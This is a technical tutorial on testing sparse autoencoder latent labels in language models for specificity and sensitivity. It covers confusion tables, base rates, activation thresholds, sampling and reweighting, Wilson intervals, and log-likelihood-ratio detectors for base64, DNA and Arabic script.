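# Specificity and sensitivity tests for sparse autoencoder latent labels

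## What a latent's label claims and how it can be wrong

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and most neurons respond to more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which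 is a weighted combination of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and computes a much longer vector $z$ of $n$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original from the few that are left. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

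$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the entries of $z$ and multiplies the sum by the constant $\lambda$, so every nonzero entry increases the loss. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with many more units than inputs could copy $x$ perfectly without explaining anything. Some newer designs get sparsity another way. For example, the TopK autoencoder that Gao and colleagues prefer has no penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest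 entries of $z$, setting the rest to zero.

Each of the $n$ entries of $z$ is a latent (many papers say "feature"). A latent's activation on a token is the number the encoder computes for it. Each latent also has a fixed direction, the column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that the decoder multiplies by the activation and adds to the reconstruction. A latent fires when its activation is above a stated threshold, usually zero. The number of latents is the autoencoder's width, and the average number that fire on one token is its L0. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, while the largest that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations from GPT-4, has 16 million latents.

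### Where the label comes from

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't assign meanings to its latents, because the loss includes only reconstruction and sparsity. To label a latent after training, a researcher runs a large corpus through the model and the autoencoder, collects the passages on which the latent fired most strongly, and looks for what they have in common.

With millions of latents, nobody can do this by hand, so language models now write most of the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to label single neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a typical later pipeline for sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description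 based on 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent had fired, with the firing tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. One latent fired in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The researchers put the cost at $200 for a million latents.

The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and specific but often failed to describe the weaker firings that make up most of a latent's activity. Sampling evenly across the range of strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much. The corpus also matters, as researchers knew before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an early language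 model, whose strongest examples in one dataset looked like song titles. In a second dataset of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the strongest examples had nothing to do with song titles, yet either set alone would have supported a confident label.

A better spread of examples and a second corpus both help with that problem, but not with a more basic one, which is that the list contains only passages on which the latent fired. If an "Arabic script" latent stays at zero on some Arabic passages, none of them can appear in the list, however many the corpus contains. As Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) write in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, activating examples show "what a feature does but not what it fails to do". Some pipelines, including one that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used, also show the labelling model a few random passages on which the latent did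 not fire. For a rare concept, these hardly ever include a missed instance, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Four cells, two error rates

Read strictly, the label "Arabic script" means that a latent fires only on Arabic script and that it fires wherever Arabic script occurs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) formalises labels this way. A label denotes a set of strings, and the unit's activation is claimed to exceed zero if and only if the input belongs to that set. Either direction of this claim can fail while the other holds.

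Checking a latent's label requires judging, without looking at the latent's activations, whether the concept is present in each token or passage. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the concept is present and whether the latent is active.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Latent fires** | true firing (TP) | false firing (FP) |
| **Latent silent** | missed instance (FN) | correct silence (TN) |

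The two error rates that matter for a label come from different lines of this table. Specificity uses the top row:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent fires}) = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Sensitivity uses the left-hand column:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent fires} \mid \text{concept present}) = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

These follow the definitions in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Bricken and colleagues had earlier stated the same two conditions more loosely, saying that the context is usually present when the latent is on, and that the latent is usually on when the context is present. The word "usually" is sensible because no published latent meets the strict standard, so it is more useful to ask how far each one falls short. Machine learning researchers normally call the two quantities precision and recall.

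### Specificity here is not the clinical kind

In medicine, specificity has a different meaning than it does here. It is a test's true-negative rate, $TN/(TN+FP)$, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both fall when false positives rise. But the clinical rate divides by all the cases where the concept is absent, which make up nearly all of a text corpus.

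Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens used by Bricken and colleagues, and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic script latent fired. Suppose, for illustration, that the latent's sensitivity is 60%. One million tokens would include 1,300 tokens of Arabic script, and the latent would fire on 780 of them and miss 520. If those 780 are 81% of all firings, the latent fires about 963 times in total, and about 183 of those firings are false.

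| | Arabic script | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Latent fires** | 780 | 183 | 963 |
| **Latent silent** | 520 | 998,517 | 999,037 |
| **Total** | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

The clinical specificity is 998,517 out of 998,700, or 99.98%, but this figure is almost uninformative because a far worse latent would score nearly as high. A latent with the same 780 true firings and 7,800 false ones would still have a clinical specificity of 99.2%, even though more than nine in ten of its firings would have nothing to do with Arabic (a precision of 9%).

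Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens in the two correct cells, has the same weakness. The latent in the table scores 99.93%, and a latent that never fired would score 99.87%. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 ways of scoring labels and rejected accuracy because the result largely depends on cases where the concept is absent and the neuron doesn't fire. They add that the problem is worse for sparse autoencoders, because training pushes latents to fire rarely.

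The table also shows why researchers have found specificity easier to check than sensitivity. About one in five of the latent's firings is false, so a small random sample will turn up errors. But someone looking for Arabic that the latent missed would have to read roughly 1,900 randomly chosen non-firing tokens per missed instance. To estimate sensitivity with a reasonable amount of reading, one has to find instances of the concept first and then check whether the latent fires on them. This is easy for Arabic script, which can be recognized by its characters. For other concepts, Anthropic notes that it is difficult to decide whether a possibly vague concept is present across a large body of text.

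Precision has a drawback of its own, which is that it depends on the base rate, the share of the corpus that contains the concept. Write $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the share of concept-free tokens on which the latent fires. Then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In the example, $f$ is about 0.018%. On a corpus where Arabic script is ten times rarer, the same latent with the same $s$ and $f$ would have 78 true firings per million tokens and still about 183 false ones. Its specificity would drop from 81% to about 30%. A specificity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which corpus it was measured on.

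Some work on sparse autoencoders does use "specificity" in its clinical sense. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether autoencoders separate the meanings of words such as "space", which can be the place where astronauts walk or the gap between someone's teeth. When a word has different meanings in two sentences, the most active latent should also differ, and specificity, $TN/(TN+FP)$, is the share of such pairs in which it does. This usage is reasonable because the test set is balanced, with 556 pairs with different meanings and 556 with the same one. The true-negative rate would not be informative if one class outnumbered the other by several hundred to one.

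### Scoring the latent and scoring the label

A second confusion is harder to spot because it swaps the names of the two error rates without changing the table. So far we have treated the latent as a detector and the presence of the concept as the truth it should match. We can also treat the latent's firing as the truth and the label as a prediction of when the latent will fire. The label "Arabic script" then predicts that the latent will fire on every Arabic token and on no others.

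False firings and missed instances now trade places. A token of Arabic on which the latent stays silent was a miss by the latent, and it becomes a false alarm by the label. Precision and recall swap with them:

- the label's recall, the share of firings that it predicts, is the latent's specificity;
- the label's precision, the share of its predicted firings that occur, is the latent's sensitivity.

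Oikarinen and colleagues set this out formally, calling the label-as-predictor view "simulation" and the latent-as-detector view "classification". They describe the choice between the two as arbitrary and note that it has led to conflicting definitions of precision in the literature. Their example is an imaginary neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the dogs and the cat. Four candidate labels score as follows.

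| Label | Specificity of the neuron (recall of the label) | Sensitivity of the neuron (precision of the label) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" in the bottom row is too broad, which shows up as low sensitivity because the neuron does not fire on half of the animals. Its specificity is still perfect, since everything the neuron fires on is an animal. A label that is too narrow, such as "dog", has low specificity instead. A researcher who only checks whether a label fits the firing examples therefore cannot tell "pet" from "animal", since both fit every example.

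This happens with real units too. Gao and colleagues recount a case from OpenAI's work on neurons in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". OpenAI's automatic method nevertheless gave a high score to a label covering every use of "stop". EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source labelling tools, uses a similar case to describe the two ways a label can go wrong. "Stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop, but only after don't" has high precision and low recall, because the unit also fires after "won't". These terms score the label; in terms of the latent, the broad label gives high specificity and low sensitivity.

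Published numbers need the same translation. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 under OpenAI's method, and found an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. Their formulas score the label. So the neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that their labels covered, and only half of the strings on which they fired fitted the label. Read the other way round, the same figures would suggest that firing was the better of the two and coverage the worse. (They are not rates for ordinary text in either case. Huang and colleagues composed the test set, partly from sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote around words fitting each label.)

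Both conventions are still in use. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data in which the true concepts are known, scores each latent as a detector of the concept it matches best, so its precision is specificity in the sense used for latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead scores the label, using a detection test in which a language model receives the label and some texts and must pick out the texts that activate the latent. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper follows is to check the denominator of its precision, which counts firings if the paper scores the latent and instances of the concept if it scores the label.

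Low sensitivity can result from a poor label or a defective latent, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Relabeling the "stop" unit as "stop after a negated verb" raises its sensitivity without changing the unit. In other cases no sensible rewording would help, because the latent does not fire on instances that resemble the ones it fires on. One known cause is absorption, in which a general "math" latent does not fire where a narrower "algebra" latent does. Tian and colleagues argue that the ambiguity is worse for latents than for neurons. Because a neuron is part of the model, a mismatch with its label is evidence against the label, whereas a latent is a learned approximation to something in the model and may itself be defective.

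### What each error costs

If a latent has low specificity, a researcher who sees it fire will often infer a concept that isn't there. In the worst case, the latent is as polysemantic as the neurons it was meant to improve on. This is why Bricken and colleagues put more effort into demonstrating specificity than sensitivity. A latent that fires only in one rare, definite context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way, even if it misses part of that context.

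Low sensitivity is harder to notice. Tian and colleagues illustrate it with a latent whose firing examples are all harmful requests. If the latent fires on every harmful request, tracing what it does inside the model can show how the model processes harmful requests in general. If it fires on only some of them, the same work shows how the model processes those particular requests, and a researcher who trusts the label will overstate the finding. A monitoring system built on such a latent would also miss harmful requests. If the latent had a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 30%, anyone browsing its examples would see almost nothing but harmful requests. Yet it would fail to fire on 700 of every thousand harmful requests sent to the model, so its not firing would be very weak evidence that a request is harmless.

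There is some evidence that harmful requests are a hard case. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat model, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round the model's refusals. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors with labelled examples, was nearly perfect even on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. Detectors built on one latent did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. The experiment gives no sensitivity figure, because Smith and colleagues did not separate false firings from missed instances and searched for the most useful latent instead of testing one that already carried the label. The results do show that the activations contained the information and that no single latent captured it well. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the autoencoder failed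 to learn the concept or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

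## Choosing the threshold, the unit of text and the sample

The 81% that Bricken and colleagues report for their Arabic script latent depends on three choices: they counted any activation above zero as firing, used single tokens as cases, and included firings of every strength. For the same latent, the figure is 98% for activations above 5 and 25% for the weakest activations. All three figures are correct, but readers can't learn much about the label from any of them without knowing the choices behind it.

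### What counts as firing

Most tests set the threshold at zero, as *SynthSAEBench* does. Zero needs no tuning, and a latent starts to contribute to the reconstruction once its activation rises above it. But a zero activation means different things in the different autoencoder designs that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes. A plain ReLU autoencoder allows arbitrarily small positive activations. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns its own threshold and sets every activation below it to zero, which removes the weakest activations. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest activations, with $k$ typically between 32 and 128, so a latent can be zero on an instance of its concept because $k$ other latents were stronger.

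A common alternative is to set the threshold at a fraction of the latent's maximum activation, which adjusts for differences in scale between latents. But the maximum is a single extreme value that tends to grow as one runs more text, and this raises the threshold. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) instead uses one threshold for the whole autoencoder, the median of all positive activations pooled across latents. That removes half of all firings, but a latent with generally small activations may lose nearly all of its firings and one with large activations hardly any. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that any one threshold suits every unit, and give this as a likely reason why scores that use the full range of activations did somewhat better in their comparison than scores that reduce each activation to yes or no.

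Raising the threshold can never raise sensitivity, because the number of concept instances is fixed and the latent cannot fire on more of them. Specificity rises only if the discarded firings were wrong more often than the remaining ones, which is usually the case.

| Activation | Share of firings | Specificity in this interval | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 70% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 20% | 70% | 2 |
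| 3 to 5 | 8% | 95% | 4 |
| above 5 | 2% | 98% | 6 |

Suppose that this latent has a sensitivity of 60% when the threshold is zero. Moving the threshold up through the intervals gives:

| Threshold | Firings kept | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 41% | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 79% | 34% |
| 3 | 10% | 96% | 14% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% | 3% |

The first step nearly doubles specificity but loses a little over 40% of the true firings. The last step adds only two percentage points of specificity and loses four fifths of the remaining true firings. Both rates have to come from the same threshold, because no single threshold gives both the 98% specificity in the bottom row and the 60% sensitivity in the top row.

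### Token, snippet or document

A latent has a separate activation on every token, but one token isn't enough to tell whether a text is about a broad concept such as neuroscience. Tests of broad concepts therefore use longer passages. Anthropic used 128-token snippets and counted a latent as firing if its activation was above zero on any token in the snippet.

Counting by snippet leaves out many token-level misses. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into several tokens, the latent that Bricken and colleagues studied typically fires only on the last one. Each earlier token is a miss when counting by token, but counting by snippet records no miss as long as the latent fires at least once in the snippet.

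Scoring snippets instead of tokens can raise or lower specificity, even for the same latent on the same text. The Arabic script latent from the earlier table has 780 true and 183 false firings per million tokens. If we cut the million tokens into about 7,800 snippets and all the Arabic sits in 20 of them, the latent will almost certainly fire somewhere in each of the 20, so its sensitivity rises from 60% to 100%. Specificity drops from 81% to 10% if every false firing lands in a different snippet without Arabic, because there are then 183 false snippets against 20 true ones. It rises to 100% if the false firings all land on punctuation inside the Arabic snippets.

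The problem is worse when the unit is a whole document. If those 183 false firings per million tokens were scattered at random, 31% of 2,048-token documents would contain at least one. For units of that length, it makes more sense to require a higher peak activation or several firings than to accept a single weak one.

The results also depend on how much text the model reads before the unit. Anthropic ran each snippet inside a context of 2,048 tokens. Tian and colleagues cut their examples down to ten tokens on either side of the firing token and found that many latents no longer fired on their own examples. They therefore dropped every latent that failed on more than a tenth of its shortened examples. This filter, together with a requirement of at least 15 firing examples in 2 million tokens, removed 79% of the latents they had sampled from an autoencoder with a million latents. They acknowledge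 that the remaining latents may be the simpler ones. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents never fired when the model read 256 tokens at a time, but only 5% never fired at 1,024. Some apparent misses therefore occur only because the text was cut short. It is safer to judge a short piece of text but compute its activations with the full context.

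### Which firings to read

Someone who reads only the strongest examples of the invented latent will report a specificity of 98%, based on 2% of its firings. A random sample of all firings avoids this, but 70% of the sample comes from the weakest interval. Bricken and colleagues wanted to see the whole activation range, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in their top examples and show others only at lower activations. They divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from them.

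Other researchers divide the firings into intervals that hold equal numbers of firings instead of covering equal ranges of strength. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on ten examples from each tenth of a latent's firings, and *DECODE* (2026) takes five from each quarter. When every interval holds the same share of the firings, the plain mean of the intervals' specificities equals the specificity over all firings. The two differ when the intervals are evenly spaced in strength, as they roughly are for the invented latent. An older study of image models, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020), preferred even spacing for looking at examples because equal shares of the data crowded the sample into the region near zero.

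Three averages are defensible for the invented latent. Here $w_i$ is the share of firings that fall in interval $i$, $p_i$ is the specificity in that interval and $m_i$ is the mean activation there.

$$\text{over all firings: } \sum_i w_i p_i = 41\%$$

$$\text{plain mean of the intervals: } \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_i p_i = 72\%$$

$$\text{weighted by activation: } \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i m_i} = 66\%$$

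The 41% is the latent's specificity on ordinary text, and anyone who wants to use the latent as an alarm needs this number.

The 66% is an estimate of the share of the latent's total activation that falls on the concept. If stronger activations have proportionally larger effects, it is the better guide to what the latent does inside the model. Bricken and colleagues could make a strong case for this in their own model, because it has only one layer and a latent's effect on the output is close to linear. They concede that the argument is heuristic for deeper models. Whether weak activations should count against a label is still disputed, notably for a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet.

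The 72% measures how well the label fits across the range of activation strengths, with each interval weighted equally. It does not describe any actual body of text, and it depends on where the interval boundaries are set. For example, splitting the top interval in two would raise it without any new observations.

Another common sample combines the strongest examples with random text, but tests that use it often fail to detect labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the correct concept for a unit with one twice as broad and checked whether the correlation between unit and concept fell, as it should. With uniformly drawn inputs, it fell for more than 99% of units. With 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, it fell for only about 60%. A few random inputs rarely include any of the extra instances that the broader concept wrongly covers, so the sample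 usually contains no evidence against the broader label.

### Weighting a sample back to ordinary text

A sample drawn equally from each interval can still give the specificity over all firings. The reader judges the sampled examples to get each $p_i$, which is the only laborious step. A computer counts the firings in each interval over a large corpus to get each $w_i$. The sum $\sum_i w_i p_i$ then weights each interval by its natural frequency.

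The correction removes the bias, but sampling noise remains. With 25 examples from each interval of the invented latent, the 95% margin of error on the 41% estimate is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 for 100 firings drawn at random. The margin is wider because three quarters of the examples come from intervals that hold only 30% of the firings. Equal sampling is still the right design for comparing weak firings with strong ones.

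The same idea works for any sampling rule. If an input has probability $p(x)$ under ordinary sampling and the researcher picks it with probability $q(x)$, its judgement should be weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used this to measure the correlation between image-model neurons and their labels. To catch rare concepts, they favoured images that strongly activated the neuron and that an image-and-text model rated as matching the label. This took about 30 times fewer human judgements than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. Every input must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for inputs that the sample could never contain.

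Reweighting matters most when a test includes silent texts. Suppose a sample has 100 tokens on which a latent fires and 100 on which it doesn't, and the concept is present in 41 of the first hundred and one of the second. Without reweighting, the sensitivity is 41 out of 42, or 98%. But if the latent fires on one token in a thousand, a million tokens contain 1,000 firings, 410 of them true, and 999,000 silent tokens. If 1% of those silent tokens contain the concept, the latent misses 9,990 instances, and its sensitivity is 4%. That estimate depends on one silent token out of a hundred, which the judge could just as well have mislabeled. Even if none of the hundred contained the concept, the true rate among silent tokens could still be 3%, which would make the sensitivity about 1%.

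Bricken and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they reweighted their automatic label scores. Their latents fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to the random examples, where the latents were almost always inactive. A label could then score well by predicting zero nearly everywhere, and even a small rate of false alarms greatly lowered its score. The weights were correct, but the random examples provided too little evidence for the weight they received.

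### How many texts

Tian and colleagues test each latent on ten newly written texts. If a latent fires on seven of the ten, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, but the uncertainty is large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends methods such as the Wilson interval for samples this small. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent texts, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

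$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Latent fires on | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

The textbook formula for a confidence interval, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, would give a result of ten out of ten an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that ten texts leave no uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns against using it for rates near 0 or 1, where a good latent's rates should be.

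Ten texts per latent are enough to estimate an average over thousands of latents, which is mainly how Tian and colleagues use them, but too few to judge a particular latent or to count exactly how many fall below a threshold. For example, a latent with a true sensitivity of 70% has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer of its ten texts.

These intervals also assume that the texts are independent, but tokens from the same document are not independent of each other. If a test uses ten tokens from each of ten documents, and outcomes within a document have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tokens carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. Drawing one case per document avoids the problem.

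The random draw of examples can change which latents score best. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated automatic label scoring with fresh random examples from the same corpus. On three of its four scores, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores across latents stayed fairly steady, so they did not reveal this instability. The paper recommends reporting the corpus, the number of firing examples and how they were selected, and the number of independent draws. Its checklist omits the threshold and the unit of text, which should also be reported.

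### Fixing the claim before the test

Researchers can also improve a result by revising any of the choices above after seeing it. Suppose four wordings of a label each have a true sensitivity of 70%, and each is tested on its own ten texts. The chance that at least one scores nine or ten is 48%, and a researcher who keeps the best wording will report that score in good faith. Trying several thresholds on the test data inflates the score in the same way.

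Researchers should write down the label's wording, the activation threshold and the unit of text, for example "Arabic script, activation above 1, single tokens", before looking at any test text. If the results lead them to improve the wording, they should test the new wording on new texts. Any tuning of the threshold should use a separate set of data.

The test must also exclude the examples used to write the label, because the label will naturally fit them. Bricken and colleagues kept the two sets of examples apart. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further and separates them by article, with about 500,000 tokens on each side. This is safer than splitting by passage, because two passages from one article share names, topic and phrasing. The paper also uses the labelling articles to set the boundaries between its activation intervals, so the test data don't influence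 them. Its test set for each latent has up to 50 firing examples and 50 random silent ones, plus up to 50 silent examples on which a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. That last group is a promising place to look for missed instances, but it isn't a random sample, so it can't give a sensitivity for ordinary text without reweighting.

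## Building a rule-based detector from a log-likelihood ratio

Computing either error rate requires knowing, token by token, whether the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues worked this out from the text alone for four concepts with recognizable characters: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, which is a way of writing binary data such as images in ordinary letters and digits. Their method, from an appendix called "Feature Proxies", gives every token a score:

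$$\text{score}(s) = \ln\frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

Here $s$ is a string of one or more tokens ending at the token in question. The numerator is the probability of that string in text belonging to the concept, and the denominator is its probability in the whole corpus. A score of zero means the two probabilities are equal, and each additional 2.3 multiplies their ratio by ten.

To estimate $P(s)$, one counts how often each token occurs in the corpus and multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in $s$. This ignores context, but it needs only one pass through the corpus, and the same estimate works for every concept. The numerator needs a separate model for each concept.

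### Base64 and DNA

The detector models base64 text as a random string. Each of the 64 characters in the alphabet (A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /) has a probability of 1/64, and any other character has a probability of $10^{-10}$. Multiplying the probabilities of the characters in $s$ gives $P(s \mid \text{base64})$. The DNA model is the same, except that A, T, C and G each have a probability of 1/4. The appendix gives the $10^{-10}$ only for base64, but a DNA detector also needs a small probability for other characters, so the examples below use the same value.

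The numerator multiplies over characters and the denominator over tokens, so a long, common token gets a very low score. With invented but plausible frequencies:

| Token | Frequency | Score as base64 |
|---|---|---|
| fr | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 |
| CAT | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.3 |
| information | 1 in 100,000 | −34.2 |
| == | 1 in 10,000 | −36.8 |

A rule that checked only whether every character belongs to the base64 alphabet would accept "information". The log-likelihood ratio rejects it because the word is common in ordinary text but would almost never appear in a random string. Tokens such as "fr", which is both an abbreviation for French and a likely piece of base64, have a ratio near zero.

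The last row of the table is a mistake, since many base64 strings end in "==". The encoding turns three bytes into four characters and fills out an incomplete final group with equals signs, which happens for two out of every three possible lengths (Josefsson, 2006, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*). Some base64 is broken into lines of 64 or 76 characters, and a version for web addresses replaces + and / with a hyphen and an underscore. Anyone writing a base64 detector has to decide whether these characters belong to the concept. If the detector's alphabet leaves out the equals sign, each time a latent fires on padding will be counted as a false firing.

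### Taking the maximum over preceding text

A latent's activation on a token can depend on the tokens before it, so Bricken and colleagues compute the score for strings of different lengths, all ending at that token, and keep the highest.

For base64 and DNA, there is no need to try every string. Both probabilities are products, so the score of a string is the sum of its tokens' individual scores. If $r_i$ is the individual score of token $i$, the highest score of any string ending there is

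$$M_i = r_i + \max(0,\, M_{i-1})$$

starting from $M_1 = r_1$. The earlier text contributes only if it raises the total.

One-token strings cause trouble for DNA. If the token "CAT" makes up one in a million tokens, its score as DNA is

$$\ln\frac{(1/4)^3}{10^{-6}} = \ln 15{,}625 \approx 9.7$$

This would make "CAT" about 16,000 times more probable in DNA than in the corpus, even in a sentence about CAT scans. Any three-letter token made of A, C, G and T scores above zero if it accounts for less than 1 in 64 of all tokens, and all such tokens are rarer than that. Bricken and colleagues therefore require at least two tokens, which changes the formula to $r_i + M_{i-1}$.

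In the phrase "(CAT scan)", the token before "CAT" is an opening bracket. If brackets make up one token in 200, the bracket scores about −17.7, and the two tokens together score −8.1. In a real DNA sequence, "AGT" followed by "CAT" would score about 19.3 in total. An acronym made only of the letters A, C, G and T could still pass if the tokenizer split it in two.

If strings can be any length, the sum can also mislabel a token that follows a long run of DNA. Ten consecutive DNA tokens like "CAT" give a score of about 97. If the next token is " and", its four foreign characters, including the leading space, lower the score by about 88, so the maximum is still above zero and the detector labels " and" as DNA. To avoid this, the code should reject any token that contains a foreign character, whatever came before it.

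### Arabic and other scripts

Writing a character model of Arabic would take more work, because Arabic text isn't a random string of letters. But recognizing Arabic script is easy, since Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, puts scripts in their own numbered ranges, or blocks. Bricken and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn the question around:

$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

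Dividing both sides by $P(s)$ removes the token frequencies from the score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \ln\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

$P(\text{Arabic})$ is the base rate, which they estimate by running the block test on a random sample of the corpus. $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ is 1 if every character in $s$ is in an Arabic block, and $10^{-10}$ if any character is not. With a base rate of 0.13%, a wholly Arabic string scores

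$$\ln\frac{1}{0.0013} \approx 6.6$$

and a string with a foreign character scores

$$\ln\frac{10^{-10}}{0.0013} \approx -16.4$$

A hundred foreign characters have the same effect on the score as one. For text made of whole characters, the score can only be 6.6 or −16.4, so it is a yes-or-no test.

Taking the maximum does not change the script score. If the token is Arabic, the one-token string already scores 6.6, and if it isn't, every string that ends with it contains a non-Arabic character. The score is therefore the same on the first Arabic word of a passage as on the hundredth. The appendix justifies the maximum with the example of an Arabic latent that fires more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic string, but the script score cannot reflect that increase.

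The appendix gives U+0600–U+06FF and U+0750–U+077F as example ranges for the block test, but Unicode now spreads the Arabic script over eleven blocks, so whoever writes the code has to choose which to include. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) warns that using block names in place of script identity "generally leads to poor results", and recommends looking up each character's script property instead. That lookup can miss characters that Arabic shares with other scripts. In the main Arabic block, 18 of the 256 positions have no script of their own for this reason, including the Arabic comma and the common vowel marks. It is better to check for Arabic in a second property, Script_Extensions, which lists all the scripts in which a character commonly appears.

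Many tokenizers store the space before a word as part of the word's first token. Applied literally, the rule gives such a token −16.4 even if the rest of it is Arabic. Stripping whitespace from both ends of a token before testing it fixes this. Full stops and European digits inside Arabic text will still count as foreign, which is correct if the label is "Arabic script" but wrong if it is "Arabic text".

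### Tokens that are part of a character

In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, most Arabic letters take two bytes. The letter ث (U+062B) consists of the hexadecimal bytes d8 and ab, and the tokenizer in Bricken and colleagues' model makes each byte a separate token. Neither token is a character, so neither can be looked up in a Unicode block.

For a single incomplete token, they estimate $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ by sampling random occurrences of it and taking the share that belong to Arabic script. The byte d8 begins only characters in the main Arabic block, so its share is close to 1 and its score is close to 6.6. The byte ab ends characters in many scripts. If 5% of its occurrences were Arabic, its score alone would be 3.6, but the two-token string d8 ab is a complete Arabic letter, so the maximum correctly rises to 6.6.

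Taking the highest score can also give a misleading result. The Cyrillic letter Ы consists of the bytes d0 and ab. If the tokenizer splits the letter into two tokens, the full string scores −16.4 as Arabic, but the byte ab is ambiguous on its own and scores 3.6. The detector therefore reports 3.6, even though the full string shows that the letter is not Arabic.

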